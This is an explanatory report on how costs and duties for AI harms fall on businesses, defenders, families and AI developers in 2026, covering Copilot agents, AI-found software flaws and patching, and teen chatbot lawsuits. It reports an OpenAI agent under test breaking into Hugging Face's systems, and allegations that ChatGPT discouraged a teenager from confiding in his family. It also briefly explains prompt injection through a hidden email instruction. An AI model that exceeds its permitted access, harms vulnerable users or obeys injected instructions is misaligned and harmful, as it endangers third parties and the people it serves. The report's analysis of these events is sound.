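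Microsoft also divides the work differently depending on the product. For ready-made Copilots, it runs the model and its safety systems, while customers train their staff, control access and check the output. Customers who build their own applications are also responsible for the design. This is a reasonable way to match each party's duties to what it controls.

The argument fails for faults that customers can't see or repair. An attacker can hide instructions in an email, and an agent that reads it may follow them as if they came from its user. Simons and colleagues describe this attack, called prompt injection, as an architectural problem of agents built on language models. The florist can limit the damage by forbidding the agent to give refunds, but she can't make the model better at recognising whose instructions to follow. Only the model's developer can do that, though suppliers such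 as Microsoft can add filters.

Microsoft also influences the choices it leaves to customers. If someone using Copilot Studio lets anybody operate an agent without logging in, Microsoft shows a warning but allows it. That is fine for a chatbot that gives a shop's opening hours, but Microsoft could block the option for agents that can read customer records. Microsoft's marketing also encourages firms to move towards "digital workers" that need little supervision, while its contracts require those firms to supervise them.

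### A florist with an agent

Copilot Studio needs little programming, so the florist could build her agent in an afternoon. Under the code of conduct, she would then have many of the duties of a software company, including testing the agent continuously, controlling its inputs and outputs, watching for fraudulent users, and documenting its abilities and limits. Unlike a bank, she probably has no specialist staff to do this work.

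Human oversight also takes time. If the agent answers 150 emails a day and she spends two minutes checking each reply, she spends five hours a day checking and might as well answer the emails herself. If she checks only the 15 that involve refunds or changed orders, she needs half an hour. The code requires "appropriate" oversight, so the shorter check may well be enough, but she can't be sure until something goes wrong.

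Better controls cost money. Agent 365, Microsoft's control panel for agents, costs $15 per user per month, or $1,800 a year for a business with ten users. SAMexpert reports that buyers also need a qualifying subscription, such as Business Premium, a plan for smaller firms. The cheaper Business Basic and Business Standard plans don't qualify. Customers don't have to use Agent 365 to meet their duties, but a small firm is unlikely to build an alternative.

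Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) lists four revisions to its terms on responsible AI use between May and November, and describes most of them as clarifications. Microsoft generally keeps its main terms fixed during a subscription, but customers must always follow the latest code of conduct.

A business that can't do all this could pay someone else to take the risk. IAPP's *Contracting around AI* notes that some suppliers offer higher liability caps with their more expensive plans, which helps customers who can afford them. Insurance is becoming less dependable because insurers increasingly limit or exclude losses from AI, according to *AI insurance gap* by the law firm Honigman. Honigman also finds that courts and regulators increasingly hold businesses responsible for the AI they use, though usually only if the business was at fault.

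The florist can best protect herself, at little cost, by letting the agent draft replies and look up orders but not send money or delete anything. Microsoft could make these limits the default for every agent that a small business builds. It could require the business to choose deliberately to lift them, and give it a plain explanation of who pays for mistakes before it does.

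## AI-assisted hacking and the work of patching

Microsoft's customers chose to use an agent, but a council that avoids AI altogether can still lose its records to a criminal who uses it. During 2026, AI models became so good at finding software flaws that organisations of every kind had to patch their systems faster, whether or not they used AI.

A vulnerability is a software flaw that attackers could use, an exploit is a working way to use it, and a patch is the repair. The software's maintainers have to write each patch, and everyone who runs the software then has to install it before it protects them.

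### The model that Anthropic held back

On 7 April, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company said it did not plan to make generally available. Mythos had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

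Anthropic gave the model to selected defenders instead. The eleven launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. This was a version of the staged release that Bernardi and colleagues recommended. It limited who could use a dangerous capability and gave defenders a head start.

Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing in June, including some in power, water and healthcare. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that a major attack on most of the company's partners could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing the first 200 by how many people an attack could affect is sensible, because one repair at Microsoft protects millions of customers. But it leaves out almost every hospital and council. They had to wait for software makers to repair their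 products, then install the patches themselves. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would eventually need such tools.

### How much better was Mythos?

Some security experts suspected a publicity stunt. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), a post on Bruce Schneier's security blog, called the project a "fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. It also criticised Anthropic for withholding details and asking for trust. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold them, since a description of an unpatched flaw is useful to attackers, but their absence made its claims hard to check.

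In June, the research group Epoch AI gathered the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which separates finding vulnerabilities from exploiting them. To measure exploiting, Epoch combined about fifteen tests into one index and compared Mythos with the trend since early 2025. Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

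The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million of free use, and people who search much harder will find more flaws even with the same tool. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data whose maintainers had already used other AI scanners. Epoch concluded that Mythos's advantage in finding flaws may lie mostly in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious.

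Anthropic seems to have been right about exploits, and the sceptics may have been right about discovery. It made little difference to the people who had to write the patches whether the flaws had been found with a better model or a bigger budget. The seven-month lead matters more, because it limits how much time Anthropic could gain by holding Mythos back. The company expected many rivals to have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

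### More flaws than people to fix them

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Organisations with their own engineers coped fairly well. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, and businesses using another Anthropic product to scan their own code patched more than 2,100 in three weeks.

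Patching was much slower for open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. Anthropic explained that many of the reports were recent, some maintainers patch flaws without announcing it, and many maintainers were overloaded. Maintainers were already dealing with a flood of poor bug reports written by AI, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

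Five months later, the backlog was far bigger. Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) showed 5,087 flaws reported to 680 projects by 2 November, with known patches for 629 of them, or 12%. The share in May was 14%, although that covered only serious flaws. Some of the newer reports may be false alarms, and maintainers have had little time to deal with the latest ones. Still, Anthropic had expected many more patches soon after May, and the share has not risen.

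AI has made flaws much easier to find without making them much easier to fix. Suppose a small project can repair one flaw every two weeks, or 26 a year. If an AI company reports one a week, the project will be 26 repairs behind by the end of the year. Researchers also normally publish a flaw 90 days after discovering it, even if nobody has patched it. That deadline works well for a large company that ignores warnings, because the company can hire more engineers. A volunteer with a day job can't, so a well-meant report can give them a deadline for work they never agreed to do.

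Anthropic didn't create these flaws, and the maintainers are better off knowing about them before criminals do. But a developer that can find thousands of flaws could also fix more of them, for example by sending a tested patch with each report. Anthropic said in June that it would gradually move its support from finding flaws to fixing them. Somebody who knows the software would still have to review each patch, because a bad patch can break every program that depends on that software.

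### The general release

On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release of such a model. A week later it released Claude Fable 5, which belonged to the same class as Mythos but had safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, June 2026). Anthropic may have finished the safeguards that week, or it may have accepted weaker ones than it had wanted. In November it paused general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, which suggests that it wasn't satisfied with them.

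Anthropic's stated condition for the release was better safeguards. It did not claim that society had become resilient, so it wasn't using other people's defences as an excuse. The defenders' readiness hardly seems to have counted, and if it had, the unpatched flaws would have been a reason to wait.

Safeguards also hinder defenders, because a request to test a system for weaknesses can look the same whether it comes from the owner or a thief. Anthropic therefore lets security professionals apply for versions with fewer restrictions, and since October it has offered three levels of access. This helps a bank with a security team but does little for a council that has nobody to apply.

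### Attacks rise in the autumn

The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes attackers combining automated hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The agency saw no new kinds of weakness. The AI agents were faster, cheaper and more thorough than human attackers, but they were also noisy and therefore fairly easy to detect.

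Unlike the NCSC, Japan's privacy regulator gave figures. It received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). That is about 52 a day, up from fewer than seven. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the number of reports doesn't show how many do. That number could also rise because a breach at one supplier leads many of its customers to report.

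The biggest emergency began when defenders found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind a huge number of websites. Forlini's *AI helped discover the PHP vulnerability* (2026) reported that an OpenAI model played a key role in finding them. OpenAI then spent two months working with researchers and security companies before the public announcement. PHP's maintainers released an urgent patch on 21 October, and Krebs on Security's *Widespread PHP Flaw May Cause Many Site Outages Today* (2026) reported that nearly 70% of websites needed the update.

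That was responsible behaviour, and AI appears to have found the flaws before any attacker did. Even so, experts told Krebs on Security that attackers were exploiting the flaws on the day the patch appeared. *Rush is on to patch AI-discovered software vulnerability* (McHugh and Burrows, 2026) reports that governments and companies worked through the night, and that the FBI advised anyone who couldn't update immediately to take their websites offline. Many did, according to *Black October* (Scribner, 2026). If just a million websites each needed an hour of work at $50 an hour, the update cost their owners $50 million.

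Some of that work can be done once for many people. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, added rules to block attacks on the flaws, giving its customers some protection before they installed the patch. A village school that runs its own site without such a service would not have had this protection.

### Who gets the blame?

The NCSC puts much of the blame on organisations that neglected their security. Its *Cyber chief* (2026) criticised "tech on the cheap" and called for urgent investment in resilience. The NCSC also thinks established good practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it has seen.

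It is largely fair to expect organisations to install patches and protect their passwords. They had this duty long before AI could hack anything, so it has not been shifted onto them. But neglecting it is now riskier, because an attacker can find a forgotten password within minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years.

But good practice couldn't have protected website owners from the PHP flaws before the patch existed. Every PHP version from the previous decade had at least one of them, and an owner such as a school secretary had no way of knowing that. Software makers are better placed to prevent such flaws, which is part of the reasoning behind the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act.

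The number of patches also makes good practice harder. The Record reported that the NCSC's technology chief had already told all organisations to prepare for a "patch wave". In November, its chief executive said that large suppliers were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most servers, had received more than a thousand fixes in a month (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). A council with two technicians has to do the same work much more often, with less time for each update.

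### Patch now or test first?

Installing a patch immediately can be a mistake, because patches sometimes break things. A careful hospital tests each patch on a spare machine first, but its systems stay exposed during testing.

In an invented example, an outage would cost a hospital £100,000 and a successful attack would cost it £2 million. If the hospital installs a patch at once, it has a 10% chance of an outage and no chance of an attack through the flaw the patch fixes. If it tests the patch for a week first, the chance of an outage falls to 1%, but an attacker may use the flaw before the patch is installed.

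| Chance of an attack during the week | Expected cost of installing at once | Expected cost of testing first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2%, with slow attackers | £10,000 | £5,000 |
| 1%, with AI-assisted attackers | £10,000 | £21,000 |

If attackers are slow, the hospital should test the patch first and expect to lose £5,000. If they are faster, it should install the patch at once and expect to lose £10,000. Its expected loss doubles even though it makes the right choice both times. Its chance of an outage is also ten times higher, so faster hacking may harm patients even if nobody hacks their hospital.

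A run of outages in November 2026 looked like this problem on a national scale, though officials found no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report by Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), lists outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA), and a network fault that stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours.

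Most of them are also poor evidence about hurried patching. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer, but didn't say what the fix was for. The NSA's outage is the best candidate. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that patching after the PHP alert had caused it by leaving some systems unable to restart properly. The NSA described the work as "scheduled routine maintenance". Both accounts could be true if the agency installed the patches during the maintenance, but one disputed case isn't enough to tell how common the problem is. The websites that went offline in October are stronger evidence, because their owners explained why it happened.

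### Who paid for the defence

AI developers have paid for some of this work, mostly by giving away their own products.

| Defenders | Their work | Help from AI developers | What they still pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large firms with early access | Find and fix flaws in their own products | Mythos, and a share of Anthropic's credits | Engineers, and the normal price once the credits run out |
| Open-source maintainers | Check reports and write patches | $4 million for organisations that support them, and AI tools for those who apply | Their own time, often unpaid |
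| American utilities, local governments and small banks | Install patches and check old systems | A share of OpenAI's $1 billion | Staff time, outages, and AI once the subsidy ends |
| Most hospitals, councils and small firms elsewhere | Install patches or go offline | Mainly indirect, through safer products | Nearly everything |

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $125 per million output tokens. It has also brought in outside security firms to check many of its findings, which saves maintainers some work. At the launch it donated much less in cash, giving $2.5 million to open-source security projects run through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation. That $4 million comes to less than $800 for each of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported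 by November, which might pay for a day of an experienced programmer's time.

OpenAI's $1 billion pledge of 3 September is far larger. It consists of subsidised access to Daybreak, the company's range of security models and products, along with training and technical support. Starting in the United States, OpenAI gives priority to defenders with small budgets: water and electricity suppliers, state and local governments, community and regional banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. It planned to extend the offer to partner countries within weeks.

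Local governments and many infrastructure operators are the right people to help because, as Cybersecurity Dive reports, they lack the resources to resist AI-assisted hackers. After a wave of attacks on American water systems, which Cyber Daily attributes to suspected Iranian hackers, OpenAI offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, access and technical help. OpenAI says they used the help to find and repair weaknesses without interrupting the water supply. It is also running a six-month pilot to train a first group of water companies and public bodies through a shared security centre.

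But Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* points out that the $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products. OpenAI wants recipients to use it within six months. If a dollar's worth of service costs OpenAI 40 cents to provide, the pledge will cost it $400 million. That would still be generous, but it would also introduce thousands of organisations to a product they may have to start paying for in March. Governments that buy their own access get half off the ordinary version but pay the standard price for the version that does more advanced research.

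Credits don't pay the people who act on what the AI finds, either. Suppose a water company uses its free credit to find 60 weaknesses, and each takes an engineer ten hours to repair and test at $70 an hour. The company needs $42,000 that it may not have. If it can't raise the money, it will have known about the weaknesses without fixing them, and will look worse after an attack than if it had never searched.

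Compared with no help, these programmes move some of the cost of defence to AI developers. Neither compensates anybody after a breach, so the loss stays with the victim and the people whose data it held. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (The Straits Times, *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny*, 2026). The immediate harm fell on Hugging Face, whoever eventually paid for the repairs.

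### Moonshot removes the hacking lessons

Developers could instead make their models worse at hacking. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from training, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The previous Kimi model had scored 33%.

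Moonshot therefore gave up 9.5 points of a 57.5-point improvement, or about a sixth. The test surely doesn't match real life, but suppose it did, and criminals used each version to attack 1,000 organisations with no other defences.

| Model | Successful attacks | Extra attacks for defenders to stop, compared with the previous model |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Kimi model | 330 | 0 |
| K3.1 Pro without the removal | 905 | 575 |
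| K3.1 Pro as released | 810 | 480 |

The removal spares defenders 95 attacks, but they still face 480 more than before. Moonshot deserves credit for accepting a weaker product.

This is probably because hacking depends heavily on general programming ability. Anthropic attributed Mythos's skill to its strength in coding and reasoning. A model that can understand a large program and work out why it fails can often find ways to make the program fail, even if the model was trained on little text about hacking. Moonshot might have had to make its model much worse at programming to remove most of the hacking ability, and few customers would have wanted such a model.

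Upstream measures can still help against hacking, but this suggests that restricting access does more than removing selected training material. Holding Mythos back kept all its abilities away from ordinary criminals for a while, whereas Moonshot offered everybody a slightly weaker version.

### Why one careful developer isn't enough

Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, so anyone can now train the model further, perhaps on the material that Moonshot left out.

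Even a complete removal would have changed little by itself, because attackers can choose among models. The hacking ability available to them is roughly:

A = max(c₁, c₂, …, cₙ)

Here each *c* is the ability of one model that criminals can use without effective safeguards. Suppose three downloadable models score 81%, 75% and 70%. If the developer of the first cut its score to 33%, attackers would use the second, and *A* would fall only from 81% to 75%. A developer's restraint therefore helps a lot only while its model is well ahead of every alternative, as Mythos apparently was in April.

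The timing of the attacks supports this. The NCSC dates the rise to September, two months before K3.1 Pro's weights were public, so attackers must already have had other models that were good enough. Nobody can recall those models. Hospitals and councils would have had more patching to do this autumn even if Moonshot, Anthropic and OpenAI had behaved perfectly.

Closed models, by contrast, run on computers that the developer controls. According to Anthropic, the US government later used export controls to order a halt to all use of Fable 5 and a newer Mythos model. Such an order could not have stopped a criminal from running a model saved on their own laptop. Anthropic has since offered newer models, but the order shows how quickly a government can act when a single company controls access to a model.

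Developers can also act against the illegal resale of access that the NCSC described. Resellers need accounts with a developer or its business customers, and the developer can look for suspicious patterns of use and close those accounts. Nobody downstream can do this work if developers don't, because a council, for example, can't tell which account an attack came from.

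## Chatbots, young people and parents

A council that has to patch its software employs somebody to do it, but when a chatbot harms a teenager, the teenager and their parents have to deal with it, and the parents may not know that the conversations are taking place. Two American families who each lost a son to suicide have sued, arguing that the companies had the duty to prevent it.

### The Raine family's case

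Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. Their complaint, *Matthew Raine and Maria Raine v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), alleges that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, gave him information about suicide and discouraged him from telling his family how he felt. His parents blame design choices such as a memory that stored personal details, humanlike expressions of sympathy and a tendency to agree with him. They also allege that OpenAI cut months of safety testing to launch the model, GPT-4o, ahead of competitors.

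*Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (Arshad, 2025) reports the family's claim that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of the son's messages but never ended the conversations. If that is true, the company could have acted on information that his parents lacked.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports the company's argument that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had shown serious risk factors for years before he used it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the complaint quotes selected parts of his chats that need more context. The 377 flags and the 100 referrals could both be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend a helpline and then continue the same conversation. The Raines allege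 that ChatGPT did this repeatedly.

### Blaming the user

OpenAI also argues that Adam Raine misused ChatGPT, as Booth (2025) reported in *ChatGPT firm blames boy’s suicide on ‘misuse’ of its technology*. According to TechSpot, the terms behind this defence forbid users to ask for advice about self-harm, and a separate clause limits how far users may rely on ChatGPT's answers.

A rule against discussing self-harm gives a model good reason to stop and get help, but it does very little to protect a suicidal teenager, who is the person least able to follow it. Californian law also lets minors cancel most contracts, so the terms may be harder to enforce against a child than against a business that builds an agent.

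Much will depend on whether OpenAI could have foreseen this kind of use. Manufacturers generally have to design for foreseeable misuse, which is why carmakers plan for crashes that careless drivers cause. OpenAI includes "unforeseeable use" among its defences. The Raines reply that it was entirely foreseeable, and quote Altman's remark that teenagers use ChatGPT "as a therapist, a life coach". In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that over a million people a week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI could not call such use unforeseeable after that estimate, but a jury would have to decide what the company knew before April 2025.

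No jury has heard *Raine* yet. In February 2026 a judge combined twelve suits against OpenAI, including *Raine*, into one proceeding (Superior Court of California, 2026). The judge also paused the cases until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). By August, a year after the Raines sued, the new judge, Ethan Schulman, had approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports.

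Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count thirteen new complaints against OpenAI in two days of October, eight of them from state attorneys general. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents several of the families, says one of the private suits concerns the death of a 15-year-old. Florida had already sued in June, and a federal judge sent its case back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

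The attorneys general mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, particularly to parents. A mother who believes that a homework tool is safe has little reason to monitor how her 13-year-old uses it, so a company that wrongly reassured her would be in a weak position to blame her for not monitoring him.

### Is a chatbot a product?

Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died in 2024 after using Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters. She sued its maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. Her case produced the first important ruling on whether chatbot makers are liable for their products as other manufacturers are.

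The classification matters because American courts generally apply strict liability to products but not to services. Someone suing over an accountant's bad advice, for example, usually has to prove carelessness, but someone burned by a badly designed toaster doesn't.

Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) notes that the federal judge, Anne Conway, let most of Garcia's claims go ahead in May 2025. She treated Character.AI as a product where the claims concerned its design features, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). That covers a missing age check but may not cover an opinion that a character expresses. She also declined, at that stage, to dismiss the case on the ground that the chatbot's output was constitutionally protected speech. Tech Justice Law, which worked on the case, stressed that the ruling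 kept Google and the founders in it. An injured family could therefore pursue the people who built and supported the app as well as the small company that ran it.

The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave both sides 90 days to complete the agreement or reopen the case. Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that they also agreed to settle four other cases. The court papers didn't disclose the terms, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit* (2026).

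The families presumably received some compensation, but the settlement didn't resolve who was at fault. The 2025 ruling only allowed Garcia to continue, and it doesn't bind the Californian court that will hear the Raines' case, where OpenAI maintains that ChatGPT is a service. European legislators have avoided this dispute by defining software as a product.

### The new protections, by who must act

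OpenAI introduced parental controls a month after the Raines sued. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes several later changes. Character.AI went further by ending open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025.

| Protection | How it works | Who must act |
|---|---|---|
| Ending open-ended chat for under-18s (Character.AI) | Minors can no longer hold free conversations with characters | The company |
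| Changes to model behaviour | Training helps the model recognise distress and point people towards help | The company |
| Age prediction | Software estimates age from account details and patterns of use, then applies stricter settings to likely minors | The company, and any adult it misjudges, who must prove their age |
| Alerts to parents | Trained staff review signs of acute distress and notify the parent | A parent links the accounts, the company detects the problem, the parent responds |
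| Parental controls | Parents can set quiet hours and switch off features such as memory and voice | A parent sets them up and the teenager accepts |
| Trusted contact, announced in February 2026 | An adult user names someone for OpenAI to notify | The user, the company and the contact |

A company can give parents a role without avoiding its own responsibility. The Raines asked the court to order parental consent, parental controls and reports to parents. But most of their other demands would place obligations on OpenAI, including automatic endings to conversations about self-harm, refusals that users can't talk their way around, and quarterly independent audits.

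Age prediction moves the most work away from families, because it protects teenagers even if their parents have never heard of it. But it mistakes some teenagers for adults and some adults for teenagers. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18, and the software recognises 90 of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the adults. Ten teenagers get the adult version, and 45 adults must prove their age with a selfie or an identity document, or accept the teenage version. OpenAI can catch more teenagers by flagging people more readily, but more adults will then have to prove their age.

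Changes to the model help all users, including lonely adults. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 91% of difficult test conversations about self-harm, up from 77% for the previous version. The improvement is large, but OpenAI chose both the test and the standard. It had also admitted in August 2025 that its safeguards could weaken during long conversations, the kind a teenager has with a confidant.

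The October paper also gives OpenAI's main estimates of how many users may be in trouble. In a given week, about 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and the same share showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. About 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI had 1.2 billion weekly users by September 2026, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. If the rates haven't changed, about 1.8 million people a week show signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 840,000 show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

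These figures don't show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, since many of its billion users will already have been in distress. They also don't separate teenagers from adults, and judging the protections for teenagers would require that breakdown.

### Do parents use the controls?

OpenAI said in February 2026 that it had seen "encouraging engagement from families" with its parental controls, but it gave no number. Figures from older platforms suggest that the number is low. Snapchat's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, told the US Senate in January 2024 that about 400,000 American teenagers had linked their accounts to a parent's, or 2% of roughly 20 million teenage users. The Washington Post reported the same month that fewer than one in ten teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision switched on by the end of 2022.

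Low uptake makes alerts much less useful, because several things must go right before one helps. The chance that a parent learns of a crisis in time is roughly:

P(parent learns in time) = P(accounts linked) × P(system detects the crisis, given linked accounts) × P(parent sees the alert in time, given detection)

If 5% of families link their accounts, the system detects 80% of crises, and parents see 90% of the alerts in time, parents learn of 3.6% of crises. Perfect detection would raise this only to 4.5%. If half of families linked their accounts, it would rise to 36%.

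Companies can get round this problem by making safer settings the default. Meta automatically put younger teenagers into restricted Instagram accounts and reported that 97% of those aged 13 to 15 stayed in them. They needed a parent's permission to loosen the settings, so the restrictions stayed in place if nobody acted.

Protections can fail even when they stay switched on. *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025), an investigation led by the former Meta engineer Arturo Béjar, tested 47 of Instagram's safety features and judged that 64% were ineffective or no longer available. Meta disputed the findings. When the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler tested ChatGPT's parental controls in October 2025, he got round them in about five minutes by signing out, as any teenager can, and opening a new account. An alert about worrying messages took around a day to arrive. This was one journalist's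 test of a new product, and OpenAI may have improved it since.

Research on older technology is no more encouraging. In *Internet Filtering and Adolescent Exposure to Online Sexual Material* (2018), Andrew Przybylski and Victoria Nash estimated from surveys of European teenagers that between 17 and 77 homes would need an internet filter to keep one young person from seeing such material. A filter is quite different from an alert about a private crisis, and a single timely alert could matter enormously. But it would be unwise to rely on a tool that few families switch on and most teenagers can easily avoid.

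Even careful parents may not use parental controls. A mother with two children and six apps would have to learn six sets of settings, then keep up as each company changed them. Some teenagers have good reason to fear what a parent would do with an alert. A safer model protects both kinds of family more than better controls do.

### What the law requires of operators

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, puts the main duties on companies that run companion chatbots, meaning chatbots that can sustain a humanlike social relationship. An operator must have a published procedure for dealing with suicidal thoughts, which must include referring users to a crisis service such as the US 988 line. If it knows that a user is a minor, it must say that the chatbot is an AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit content.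 From July 2027, operators must also report to the state each year how often they referred users to crisis services.

SB 243 also lets people injured by a violation sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual damages, whichever is greater. A family that sues under the law can point to a specific duty the company broke, which should be easier than persuading a court that a chatbot's design was defective.

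The duties are fairly light. An operator need never send a reminder to a teenager who chats for two hours and fifty minutes every night. Because the extra protections apply only when the operator *knows* that a user is a minor, a company might prefer not to learn its users' ages. From January 2027, another Californian law will address this by requiring operating systems and app stores to pass on a user's age bracket. Whoever sets up a child's phone will have to enter the child's age, a small, one-time task for parents.

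Governor Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, on the day he signed SB 243. The vetoed bill would have barred companies from offering children companion chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or pose certain other dangers. Newsom worried that it would in effect ban minors from using such tools at all. The veto left more of the job of protecting children to families than the bill would have, but he explained his decision publicly.

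Other states have followed. Since November 2025, New York has required companion chatbots to detect and respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. Washington and Oregon passed laws in early 2026 that take effect in January 2027. Washington's law also restricts manipulative ways of keeping minors engaged, such as a chatbot acting hurt when a child wants to leave. Only the company can comply with that restriction, which addresses the core of the Raines' complaint about design. The Californian bill on age checks and parental controls that Lehane endorsed in September 2026 would add to companies' work, but the controls would still depend on parents using them.

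### School bans in New York and Los Angeles

The two largest American school districts didn't wait for companies or legislators. In September 2026 New York City banned students in elementary and middle schools from using generative AI, while Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, according to Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?*

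New York's ban mostly covers children who are below the companies' minimum age, which is 13 for ChatGPT, or who have only just reached it. It leaves out high-school students, who include most of the teenagers allowed to use ChatGPT. Los Angeles includes them, so it covers pupils of Adam Raine's age but also takes a study tool from 17-year-olds who may use it sensibly.

Schools can block websites on their own networks and machines, but neither policy can do much about a phone in a bedroom at night, so parents have to deal with use elsewhere. Teachers have to enforce the bans. Neither ban places any requirements on AI companies, although losing two very large customers may make them take notice.

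The bans are easier to justify as education policy, though the evidence there is thin too. A Stanford review described in Education Week's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (November 2026) found that only 52 of 1,686 papers could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. A school could reasonably allow AI for explanations and practice and ban it for doing students' work, if it could reliably tell these uses apart.

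### Can lessons protect young people?

AI literacy means understanding what AI can do, how it works and when to distrust it. Lessons can plausibly help a 14-year-old check a false answer or recognise a faked picture, but it is much less clear that they would protect a child in distress late at night.

The closest large body of evidence concerns older media. *Media Literacy Interventions* (Jeong, Cho and Hwang, 2012) combined 51 studies of lessons on subjects such as advertising and violence, and found a respectable average benefit of 0.37 standard deviations. However, the outcomes included what people knew and believed as well as what they did. The finding also may not carry over to chatbots, which, unlike advertisements, can reply to children and remember their secrets. There appears to be no trial showing that AI literacy lessons reduce self-harm or unhealthy dependence on chatbots. The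 OpenAI Foundation's planned research on young people could usefully include one.

The Raines' complaint suggests that knowing what a chatbot is may not stop a young person from bonding with it. According to the complaint, Adam Raine said he felt close only to ChatGPT and his brother, so he evidently knew that he was talking to an AI product. His parents allege that he came to feel a genuine bond with it anyway. Neither a lesson on how language models predict words nor the reminders that SB 243 requires would have told him anything that obviously breaks such a bond.

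AI literacy might do more for the adults around a child than for the child. A parent who knows that teenagers confide in chatbots can ask their own child about it, and a teacher can learn which changes in a pupil's behaviour to ask about. These benefits are modest, and they don't depend on lessons making up for a badly designed product.

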